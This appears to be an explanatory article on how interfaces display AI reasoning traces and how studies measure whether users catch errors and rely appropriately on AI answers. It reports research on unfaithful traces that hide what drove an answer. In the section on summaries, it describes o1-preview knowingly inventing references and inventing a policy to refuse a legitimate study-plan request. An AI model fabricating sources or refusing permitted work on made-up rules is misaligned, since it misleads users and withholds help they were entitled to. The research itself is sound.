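# Interface designs that help users check the reasoning traces of AI models

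## What a reasoning trace is and what checking one involves

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. Chat assistants and programming tools show users some version of the trace, partly so that they can check the answer. Designers have tried presenting it in many ways, including folded panels, summaries, labelled steps, graphs, links to sources and warnings on doubtful steps. Some of these designs help people find mistakes, while others mostly make the answer more convincing.

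In 2022 researchers found that language models solved more multi-step problems when the prompt contained worked solutions, or just the words "Let's think step by step". The steps the models wrote became known as a chain of thought. Developers later trained models to write one unprompted, as *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a paper on visualizing traces, summarizes. In the best-known published training recipes, the reward depends mainly on the final answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, rewarded its R1-Zero model for correct answers and proper formatting, but not directly for the content of the steps. This kind of training favours text that leads to correct answers, but does not specifically make that text a good proof or easy to read.

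### What a trace contains

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the traces of DeepSeek's R1 model, divides a typical trace into four parts. The model first restates the problem. It then breaks the problem into pieces and reaches a first answer, in a long stretch that the study calls the bloom cycle. Next come one or more rounds of reconsideration, which open with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". The trace ends with a short expression of confidence and the final answer. There is no separate planning part because R1 plans as it goes.

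*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, sorts individual steps by type for its own analysis. Forward reasoning works from known facts toward the solution by calculation or deduction, and backward chaining works from the goal back to the inputs. Verification checks a computed result against a known condition. Backtracking abandons one line of reasoning for another. Subgoal setting announces a sub-problem, and a leftover category holds restatements that add nothing new. A person checking the answer mostly needs the working steps that are not later abandoned, but in raw text they are mixed with everything else.

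Abandoned attempts in a trace are hard to interpret. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) labelled the backtracking in 6,000 traces that one open model, Qwen3-8B, wrote on competition mathematics problems. An early, isolated correction often went with sound reasoning. Wrong traces more often than correct ones had serious reversals that persisted and clustered late. A run of "Wait"s near the end of a trace should therefore probably concern a reader, but a single one near the start should not cause much concern.

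Traces can be very long. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, from the time of GPT-5.5, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response, where a token is a word or part of one. Felder and colleagues cite an average of more than 15,000 tokens for a small open model on mathematics questions, or roughly ten thousand words of ordinary prose. People skim text this long, according to the eye-tracking research they review, and someone who is skimming can easily miss one wrong number.

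### The trace and its display format

The trace is what the model wrote. The display format is how the interface shows the trace, or something made from it, to the user. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) make the same distinction in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, but call the display format a "reasoning representation".

A reasoning trace and its display can fail separately. The display can make a sound trace impossible to follow, or hide a flaw in the trace. Often the user sees only the display. OpenAI, for instance, withholds the raw reasoning tokens and offers a summary.

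### A worked example

A library receives 8 boxes of 15 books. It puts a quarter of the books in the children's room, lends one third of the remaining books to a school, and shelves the rest in the main hall. Each shelf holds 10 books. How many shelves does the library need in the main hall?

Suppose a model writes this trace:

1. I need the number of books that end up in the main hall, then the number of shelves.
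2. 8 boxes of 15 books make 120 books.
3. A quarter of 120 is 30, so 90 books remain after the children's room.
4. The library lends one third to the school: 120 ÷ 3 = 40 books.
5. That leaves 90 − 40 = 50 books for the main hall.
6. 50 ÷ 10 = 5, so the main hall needs 5 shelves.

The correct answer is 6. Step 4 takes a third of all the books, but the school gets only a third of the 90 that remain.

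To catch this, a reader has to recall the premises. The phrase "the remaining books" is in the problem but missing from step 4, so someone who reads only the trace has nothing to compare the step with. Next, the reader has to test the step itself. Its arithmetic is right, since 120 ÷ 3 is 40, so a reader who only redoes the sums will pass all six lines. The error is the choice of 120. Finally, the reader has to follow the 40 through steps 5 and 6, which perform correct operations on a wrong number and give an answer that is one shelf short. A reader who objects to step 5 has achieved error detection, which is noticing that something is wrong, but not error localization, which is identifying the step where it went wrong.

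Lim and colleagues planted two kinds of mistakes in correct traces to see whether people could find them. The mistake in step 4 is what they call an incorrect premise, a fact or assumption that contradicts the problem or an earlier step. If the line had read 90 ÷ 3 = 40, the mistake would have been an incorrect calculation, and a reader could have caught it without going back to the problem.

Real traces can also include corrections. If a seventh line began "Wait, it should be a third of the 90" and the model then reworked the rest, the error in step 4 would not affect the answer. The reader of a long trace therefore has to keep track of which steps the model has since replaced. The display may also leave out the evidence needed to find an error. A summary such as "found how many books were left after the children's room and the loan, then divided by ten" fits the flawed trace and the correct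 one equally well.

### Faithfulness

A display can help a user check whether the argument in a trace holds, but it cannot show that the argument produced the answer. Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects what produced the answer, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes as the intermediate information the model relied on. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert favours option B, and counts how often the trace mentions the hint in cases where it changed the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites rates from a 2025 experiment of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. His own runs on 12 open-weight models gave rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. The exact rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results spanning 12.9 percentage points. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that,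 across nine open-weight models, a model's internal state often indicated the final answer before the text reached it, and the text continued anyway. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reviewing this literature, notes that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to perform well. A user looking at a single trace cannot easily tell whether the model needed them.

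### Verifiability: the argument of Fok and Weld

An unfaithful trace may be good enough for a librarian who only wants to know how many shelves to buy. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defends roughly this view for AI explanations in general. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation, and that faithfulness matters less for a single decision. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification can still be checked.

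Fok and Weld use a maze as their model case. An AI reports that a route to the exit exists. Without an explanation, the user can either believe it or solve the maze alone. If the AI also draws the route, the user can check the claim by tracing it. They compare the drawn route to a certificate in computational complexity theory, a proposed solution to a hard problem that takes very long to find but little time to check. Most explanations in the research literature don't make the AI's answer this easy to check. For example, highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive may reveal something about the AI, but the user still has to read the review to know whether the AI is right.

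As evidence, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from earlier experiments, recording whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone. Both were true in five tasks (a maze, trivia questions, questions on Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations), and neither was true in 21. In the remaining three, the person and the AI together did better than either alone, but they also did so when the AI gave only its recommendation and confidence score, without an explanation. The close fit calls for some caution because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already published. The table is therefore more useful as a summary of their hypothesis than as a test of it.

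They also conjecture that if the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, drawing all three routes should help, but drawing only one should not, because the user would still have to work out the other two. Similarly, a trace that recommends the best of several options but argues only for that one leaves the user to work out the others.

The argument applies less well to reasoning traces, because checking a trace tells the reader less about the answer than checking a route through a maze. If all six steps were sound, the answer would be right, but an answer reached through an unsound step may be right or wrong. For example, if the library's shelves held 12 books instead of 10, the flawed trace would end with 50 ÷ 12, which rounds up to 5 shelves. The correct calculation, 60 ÷ 12, also gives 5. Fok and Weld recognize this case, "right for the wrong reason", and concede that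 the reader must either solve the problem from scratch or risk rejecting a correct answer.

Models have given correct answers alongside invalid traces in maze planning and question answering, according to earlier studies that Puduppully and colleagues cite. Their own experiment used synthetic grade-school problems with a record of every quantity and the quantities it depends on, so a program could check each step of a trace. They trained a small model, about the size of GPT-2, on valid traces only. On problems like those in its training, correct answers and valid traces nearly always went together. On the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, the same fault as in step 4.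 The 31.6% figure may not hold for the far larger models people use. Still, a bad step gives a reader reason to recheck the answer but doesn't establish that the answer is wrong.

### Cost and benefit: the argument of Vasconcelos and colleagues

Checking also has to be worth the effort. Many experiments had found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance, which is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and some researchers attributed this to cognitive bias. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose instead that people choose between doing the task themselves, checking the AI's explanation, and just accepting the answer, by weighing the effort of each against what a right answer is worth to them. On this account, people in the earlier experiments skipped checking because reading the explanation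 took about as much work as doing the task.

Five studies with 731 participants also tested the idea with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its route, which ran through a wall whenever the choice was wrong.

- **Harder tasks.** The highlighted route made no measurable difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and reduced it in large ones (50 by 50). Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in the middle size as well and did not find one.
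- **Easier explanations.** A route drawn on the maze led to less over-reliance than the same route in words ("left, up, right"). The worded version did no better than no explanation. When the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.
- **Higher stakes.** Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

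In the last study, participants could give up part of their pay to get an explanation, and they gave up more for a drawn route than for one described in words.

Of these formats, the worded route is the closest to a raw reasoning trace, so its failure is relevant to checking traces. Every error in the drawn route was visible as a line through a wall. Few traces make errors that easy to see, and nothing in step 4 of the library problem stands out like that. A display can reduce the specific work that checking a step requires. For example, placing the sentence about the remaining books beside step 4 would save the reader from having to look back at the problem, whereas putting each step in its own box would not.

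In an experiment with actual traces, reported in *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten logic questions like those in law school admission tests, with an AI's help. Those who saw full traces got 5.46 right on average, against 6.18 for those who saw only answers. (The full traces came from a different model that had the same score on these ten questions.) Vasconcelos and colleagues expected, and found, more over-reliance when explanations were harder to use, so their cost-benefit account would lead one to expect a long trace to do no good. Fernandes and colleagues count the result against that account because they take the account to imply that effortful explanations reduce over-reliance, which is the opposite of what it predicts.

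Two other results from the same experiment are harder to reconcile with the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. People who saw full traces reported about the same workload as people who saw none, so if effort put them off, they did not register it as effort. This may be because those who skimmed the traces never made the effort, and 35% of the full-trace group did describe using the AI as their main source of answers. The second result is a stronger objection. The full-trace group believed they had got 7.91 out of ten questions right, which was more than two too many. Weighing effort against benefit requires some idea of how likely one is to be wrong, and people who overrate their score by that much will see little to gain from checking, however easy the display makes it.

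## How error detection and reliance are measured

A good display should lead people to reject more of a model's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. A study that measures only how people respond to wrong answers can make a display look better than it is. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 reported over-reliance as a separate measure, but only eight reported under-reliance.

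An invented example shows why both matter. A model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and users accept or reject each one. With display A, they reject 8 wrong answers and 4 right ones. With display B, they reject 14 wrong answers and 16 right ones.

| Measure | Formula | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | wrong answers that users reject ÷ all wrong answers | 8/20 = 40% | 14/20 = 70% |
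| False-alarm rate | right answers that users reject ÷ all right answers | 4/80 = 5% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Over-reliance | wrong answers that users accept ÷ all wrong answers | 12/20 = 60% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Under-reliance | right answers that users reject ÷ all right answers | 4/80 = 5% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Overall appropriate reliance | (wrong answers that users reject + right answers that they accept) ÷ all answers | 84/100 = 84% | 78/100 = 78% |
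| Sensitivity, d′ | z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Criterion, c | −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] | 0.95 | 0.16 |

### Hits, false alarms and reliance

The hit rate is the share of errors that users catch, and over-reliance is the share they let through, so the two add up to 100%. Under-reliance equals the false-alarm rate when users judge answers. The two can differ when users judge traces, because a user who correctly reports a bad step may then reject a correct answer.

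Overall appropriate reliance is the share of all answers that users correctly accept or reject. The accuracy of their work may be lower, because someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

Localization accuracy applies to traces with an error in a known place:

localization accuracy = flawed traces in which the user names the faulty step ÷ all flawed traces

If users of display B name the faulty step in only 7 of the 20 flawed traces, their localization accuracy is 35%, even though their hit rate is 70%. Guessing raises this score more when traces are short. Lim and colleagues let participants choose a numbered step, "no error" or "I cannot determine", and their traces averaged just under four steps. A participant who vaguely suspected an error and picked a step at random would have been right about a quarter of the time, compared with one time in 50 for a 50-step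 trace.

### Discernment and suspicion

Users catch six more errors with display B than with display A, but they also reject 12 more right answers, so overall accuracy falls from 84% to 78%. Someone who accepted every answer without checking would score 80%.

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a user can tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily they reject answers in general. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that every answer seems more or less suspicious to the user, that wrong answers seem more suspicious on average, and that the user rejects any answer that seems more suspicious than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between how suspicious wrong and right answers seem on average, measured in standard deviations. A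 user who can't tell them apart has a d′ of zero.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For display A, d′ is −0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.392. For display B, it is 0.524 − (−0.842) = 1.366. The criterion c, which gives the position of the threshold, drops from 0.95 with display A to 0.16 with display B, so display B makes users more suspicious without making them better at telling errors from correct reasoning.

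Display B may still be the better choice. Compared with display A, it prevents six missed errors but causes 12 more false rejections, so it is worth using if a missed error does more than twice as much harm as a false rejection, as it would for a nurse checking drug doses.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind in an experiment where 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. A hit meant recognizing a theme that was present. Some people worked alone, some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. In all three versions with a recommendation, people needed less evidence to say yes than those working alone, but d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. Each person did only 20 puzzles, so the experiment could have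 missed a modest difference in d′.

Overall appropriate reliance can also rise without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. If most advice is right, anything that makes people more willing to accept it tends to raise overall appropriate reliance.

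### Confidence

A display may change how sure people are without changing what they decide. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so someone who is 80% confident on average and right 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 points. The Brier score compares confidence and outcome for each judgement separately:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right judgement and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

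Suppose two people each get eight of ten multiple-choice questions right. Ann says she is 80% sure every time. Ben says 90% for the eight he got right and 40% for the two he got wrong. Both have a mean confidence of 80%, so neither is overconfident, but Ben's Brier score is better, at 0.04 to Ann's 0.16. Only Ben knows which answers to recheck. Fernandes and colleagues call this ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity. They measured it by asking for a confidence rating after every problem, because a single estimate of one's total score at the end can reveal overconfidence but not sensitivity.

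### Comparing the final answer with the user's first answer

The counts for displays A and B leave out what users would have done without the model. Someone who accepts a right answer may have checked it, or may have reached the same answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. They leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, since those don't show whom the person relied on. They describe the remaining cases with two rates:

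relative AI reliance = cases in which the user switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases in which the user starts wrong and the AI is right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the user keeps a right answer ÷ cases in which the user starts right and the AI is wrong

In one experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant increase, and left relative self-reliance roughly unchanged (71.9% without highlights, 69.5% with). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), by contrast, explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, so either rate alone would have been misleading.

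Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for a stricter outcome, in which the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Their own participants did not achieve this, since their accuracy with highlights (56.3%) was not significantly better than their accuracy before seeing the advice (53.9%).

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, show how the two rates determine final accuracy. Let p be the probability that the user alone is right and q the probability that the AI is right. If these are independent, and users never abandon an answer that the AI shares, then:

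final accuracy = pq + p(1 − q) × relative self-reliance + (1 − p)q × relative AI reliance

Across ten datasets, people who initially disagreed with correct advice adopted it 34% of the time, and people who initially disagreed with wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. For a user who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, those rates give a final accuracy of about 75%, compared with 80% if the user accepted all of the AI's advice.

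Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition of over-reliance mixes up two faults. People may follow the AI too often, or they may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information, and say that a person over-relies only if their level is higher than the ideal. They then divide the points a person loses into two parts:

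reliance loss = ideal score − best possible score at the person's reliance level

discrimination loss = best possible score at the person's reliance level − the person's score

(They also divide both losses by the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain from combining the human and the AI, which puts different studies on one scale.)

For example, a user and a model might disagree on ten questions, with the model right on seven and the user right on three. The screen shows enough information to tell who is right on each question. A user who follows the model on seven questions has the ideal reliance level. But if the model is wrong on two of those seven, the user gets six answers right instead of ten, and all four lost answers count as discrimination loss. A user who always followed the model would get seven right and lose the other three to over-reliance.

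This division can change what a designer should fix. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that over-reliance was why explanations did not help people answer law school admission questions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but lost very little by doing so. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have recovered few of the lost points.

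### Why ratings cannot replace these measures

Asking people how much they trust a display, how clear it is or whether they prefer it is easier than counting errors. These ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who rated their own reliance on the AI higher also tended to follow its recommendations more often (correlation 0.425). But following a recommendation helps only if it is right, and the rating doesn't measure whether people followed right recommendations or wrong ones.

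*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared ratings with performance directly. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food and judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI made recommendations that were right 75% of the time. It explained half of them by showing four similar plates and the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognized.

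Of the 65 people who saw explanations, 65% placed more trust in the AI that listed ingredients than in the one that showed similar plates, and 63% preferred it. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with similar plates. When it was right, the results were close (81% and 78%). A designer who went by preference would have picked the display that helped people less when the AI was wrong. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, but a nearly identical repeat of the experiment gave the same main results.

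Buçinca and colleagues also tried a proxy task, an artificial exercise that stands in for the real decision. They told 183 other people the true fat content and asked them to predict what the AI would decide. Accuracy was now the same with both explanations, and most people preferred the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suspect the results differed because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but can ignore it when making their own. Thinking aloud may have a similar effect, since eight of the 11 people who talked through the real task preferred the similar plates.

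Studies of reasoning traces face the same problem. Asking readers which step matters most is a proxy task. Asking them to find the error, as Lim and colleagues did, is also partly a proxy, because it measures what people can do when told to look, and many users of a chat assistant may never look. Schemmer and colleagues require people to give a first answer before they see the advice, but even this may change behaviour by making them think first. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a similar procedure.

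### What a sound study needs

The share of wrong answers can determine which display performs better. If hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, display B would have the higher overall accuracy if more than a third of the answers were wrong. With half of them wrong, its accuracy would be 75%, compared with 67.5% for the other display. Fernandes and colleagues used problems on which the AI was right only half the time, and Schemmer and colleagues chose their reviews to give the same proportion. This provides plenty of errors to study, but it favours displays that make people suspicious. If only 5% of answers were wrong, a missed error would have to be more than 9.5 times as harmful as a false rejection for display B to be the better choice. A study also needs correct items to measure false alarms. With only flawed traces, a participant who reported an error every time would get a perfect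 hit rate.

An experiment should include a group that sees the model's answer without any trace or explanation. In the food experiment, people got 46% of the questions right without AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. Without the recommendation-only group, readers could have attributed the full 28-point gain to the explanations, which added six points.

The displays being compared should have the same content. If a graph leaves out a premise that the text includes, people may do worse because of the omission rather than the graph format. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a model write one argument map, then derived both a text and a graph from it. Lim and colleagues had a model solve each problem separately in six formats and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. This made the answers the same across formats, but not the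 wording or length. Only 27 of 140 candidate problems qualified, and those were probably the easier ones.

When researchers inject errors into reasoning traces, they know exactly where each error is, which they need to score whether users locate it. They can also put similar errors into every format. But injected errors reflect what researchers expect mistakes to look like, and a model's own mistakes may be more plausible or may come from a misreading that runs through the whole trace. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the type and position of an injected error may affect how people check. Including some naturally wrong traces would show whether the display that works best for injected errors also works best for the model's own.

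Researchers should also record time, because people might catch more errors simply by spending longer on each answer. In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while those who got only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

A study needs many judgements, especially of wrong answers. Even the 100 answers in the invented example are too few. With 20 wrong answers per display, the 95% confidence intervals for the hit rate overlap, running from about 19% to 64% for display A and from about 46% to 88% for display B. In Lim and colleagues' error-detection task, each of the 50 participants judged each format once, so there were at most 50 judgements per format, split between correct and flawed traces.

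Small numbers of trials also make it hard to calculate d′ for each person. Someone who rejects no right answers has a false-alarm rate of zero, and z(0) is minus infinity, so d′ has no finite value. A common remedy, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. If each person sees only three wrong answers, the corrected hit rate is 87.5% for someone who catches all of them and 12.5% for someone who catches none, so a person's d′ depends heavily on the correction.

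## Full, collapsed and summarised traces

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer users a summary of the reasoning trace, while DeepSeek shows the full text. The companies' stated reasons mostly concern safety, speed and competition rather than helping users check the reasoning. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, neither full traces nor summaries helped people get more answers right, though both made them trust the AI more.

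### How practice changed

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 with its traces hidden from users. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), cites user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces, for example to look for signs that the model is manipulating the user. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the model can write freely, so it did not want to train the traces to follow its content policies. It also did not want users to read traces without that training. It acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages and said it tried to compensate by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

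Some developers objected. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he was "not at all happy" with the decision. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning.

DeepSeek did the opposite with its R1 model in January 2025. It told developers in its documentation that they could view, display and "distill" the traces, which means using them to train another model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, but the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page in Amazon's AWS documentation.

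### What the products show

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) recorded what seven providers showed in their apps and in their programming interfaces for developers (APIs) in March 2026. The table combines the paper's findings on apps with the companies' API documentation from later in 2026.

| Company | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary if the developer asks for one | Summary |
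| Anthropic | Summary, which newer models leave out unless the developer asks | Summary |
| Google | Summary if the developer asks for one | Summary |
| DeepSeek | Full trace | Full trace |

Of the other three providers, Qwen and Mistral showed full traces in both their apps and their APIs, while xAI showed a summary in its app and nothing in its API. Chen and colleagues say Anthropic's API returns raw reasoning, with Claude Opus 4 as their example, but this conflicts with Anthropic's and Amazon's documentation.

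Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can ask for a summary or leave the reasoning out. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, leave it out by default. The main benefit is that the answer starts to appear sooner. A third setting, still in testing, shows only the short progress updates that some models write between actions, such as a note that the model has found the cause of a bug and is about to edit a file. Anthropic says that summaries provide the full benefit of the model's reasoning "while preventing misuse", but does not specify the misuse. If users ask for the trace in the answer instead, several models may refuse.

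OpenAI likewise sends a summary only if the developer requests one, and some developers must first verify their organization. OpenAI does report how many reasoning tokens the model used. In one sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning that the developer paid for but could not see. Developers can estimate roughly how much a summary leaves out by comparing its length with the reasoning token count. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run, does show its full traces.

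Google also returns only summaries of Gemini's reasoning. It advises developers to study them when the model gives an unexpected response, to see how it broke down the task and correct its course. This advice helps people who already know that an answer is wrong, but users who can't tell have nothing to signal that they should check the summary.

DeepSeek's V4 models return the chain of thought in a separate field alongside the answer, according to their documentation, *Thinking Mode*. The developer can then show the full chain of thought, collapse it or discard it.

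Fernandes and colleagues note that ChatGPT typically puts its reasoning summary in a drop-down panel. This is a form of progressive disclosure, which means showing an overview first and details only when the user asks for them. Collapsing the text keeps the screen tidy for people who don't want to check it. But when the full trace is hidden, the panel contains only the summary, so a user who finds a suspicious line can't open the full trace to check it.

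Users also have to choose to open a collapsed panel, and those who don't doubt the answer have little reason to. Fernandes and colleagues left this format out of their experiment to keep it simple, but a separate experiment found no difference between showing reasoning immediately, after a delay or on request.

### How a provider makes a summary

A provider's summary is a second AI-generated text, based on the trace. OpenAI (2024) explains in its o1 system card that a separate summarizer model wrote the summaries in ChatGPT. Anthropic also uses a separate model to write summaries, and the reasoning model never receives them. A mistake in the summary therefore can't affect the answer, and the reasoning model can't correct it.

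Summaries can appear while the model is still working. Google offers a choice between one summary at the end and a series of partial summaries along the way. A partial summary cannot cover what the model writes later. In the library problem, for instance, a summarizer might report that the school borrows 40 books before the model corrects the number to 30. The reader learns about the correction only if a later summary mentions it.

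The summarizer may also be trained for goals other than accuracy. OpenAI trained its summarizer to avoid disallowed content, and tested it by giving o1-preview a standard set of requests that the model should refuse. The summary contained disallowed content when the answer did not in only 0.06% of cases. A summary that left out a faulty step would still have passed this test.

A model may reason without returning a summary, so an empty panel doesn't mean that it answered without reasoning. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply on the company's behalf called missing summaries "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the model had access to tools. In *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese version of its guide, Google tells developers to allow for missing summaries, which can occur when the reasoning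 includes images.

### What a summary can leave out

How much a reader can check depends on what the summarizer keeps. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample summary for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21, and anyone who can multiply can check every line. OpenAI's sample is for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary begins with the answer, Paris, and describes it as a well-known fact. Most of the rest is about how to write the reply, including whether to add a hint of the city's charm. There is little to check in it, but the question also needs little reasoning. Both are short examples from manuals, and a summary of a 10,000-word trace has to leave out far more.

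A summary can easily leave out a model's doubts because they are often brief. OpenAI's system card describes an experiment in which GPT-4o checked more than 100,000 of o1-preview's traces and answers for signs of deception and flagged 180. In 43 cases, o1-preview had made something up and its trace contained evidence that it knew this, usually after a user asked for references that it could not look up. In one example, the trace suggested that the model knew it couldn't find real papers, but it listed papers anyway. OpenAI searched for the first one and could not find it. A reader of the full trace would have had good reason to check the references, whereas a summary such as "gathering papers on X-ray optics" would have made them look genuine.

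A trace can also help a user check a refusal. In another 91 of the flagged cases, the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. One user wanted a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model decided in its trace that writing one would be academic cheating, and replied with a one-line apology. With the trace, the user could have seen the mistaken rule and challenged it. These cases made up less than 0.1% of responses, and the prompts were synthetic.

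Summaries are also likely to omit dead ends, which seem irrelevant once the model has moved on. Suppose the model solving the library problem first gets 5 shelves, tries again and gets 6, then returns to 5 without explaining why. A summary might say only that it calculated the number of books and divided by ten to get 5, so the reader would not learn that it had also reached 6. In Rezazadeh and Davoodi's study, late reversals were more common in wrong traces than in correct ones, so a summary that omits them removes a useful warning.

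A summarizer could even hide an error by correcting it. The faulty step in the library trace takes a third of all 120 books instead of a third of the 90 that remain. A summarizer that has seen the problem might describe this step as "lending a third of the remaining books to the school", which is what the model should have done. The summary would then give the wrong answer after describing a correct calculation that the model never did. If it also gave the numbers, a careful reader could still notice that a third of 90 is not 40.

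Full traces avoid these problems, but people find them hard to use. Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users, aged 21 to 31, to look for errors in a sample trace. Three complained that it was too long or had no summary, and four said they could not trace conclusions back to their premises. They suggested shorter formats that highlight assumptions and turning points. A summary made for checking would therefore keep much of what an ordinary summary is likely to drop.

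### The experiment by Fernandes and colleagues

In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, one group saw full traces, one saw summaries and one saw only answers. The 559 participants lived in the United States and came from an online research platform. One of the ten law school test problems asked which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common.

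The problem appeared on the left of the screen and an AI chat on the right. Participants had to send the AI at least one message per problem, and could ask as many more questions as they liked. The researchers chose problems on which the AI got five out of ten right, but didn't tell participants this. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another saw a short summary of its reasoning, followed by the answer. The third watched the full trace appear, and could then press a button to see the answer.

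After each problem, participants rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. At the end they estimated how many problems they had got right and filled in questionnaires about the AI. Fernandes and colleagues had preregistered their predictions that both kinds of trace would improve scores and that summaries would give people the most accurate view of their own performance.

| Average result | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
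|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participant's own estimate of that score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Confidence per problem | 80.7% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| Overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) | 18.9 points | 26.5 points | 22.2 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
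| Interest and enjoyment, from −3 to +3 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

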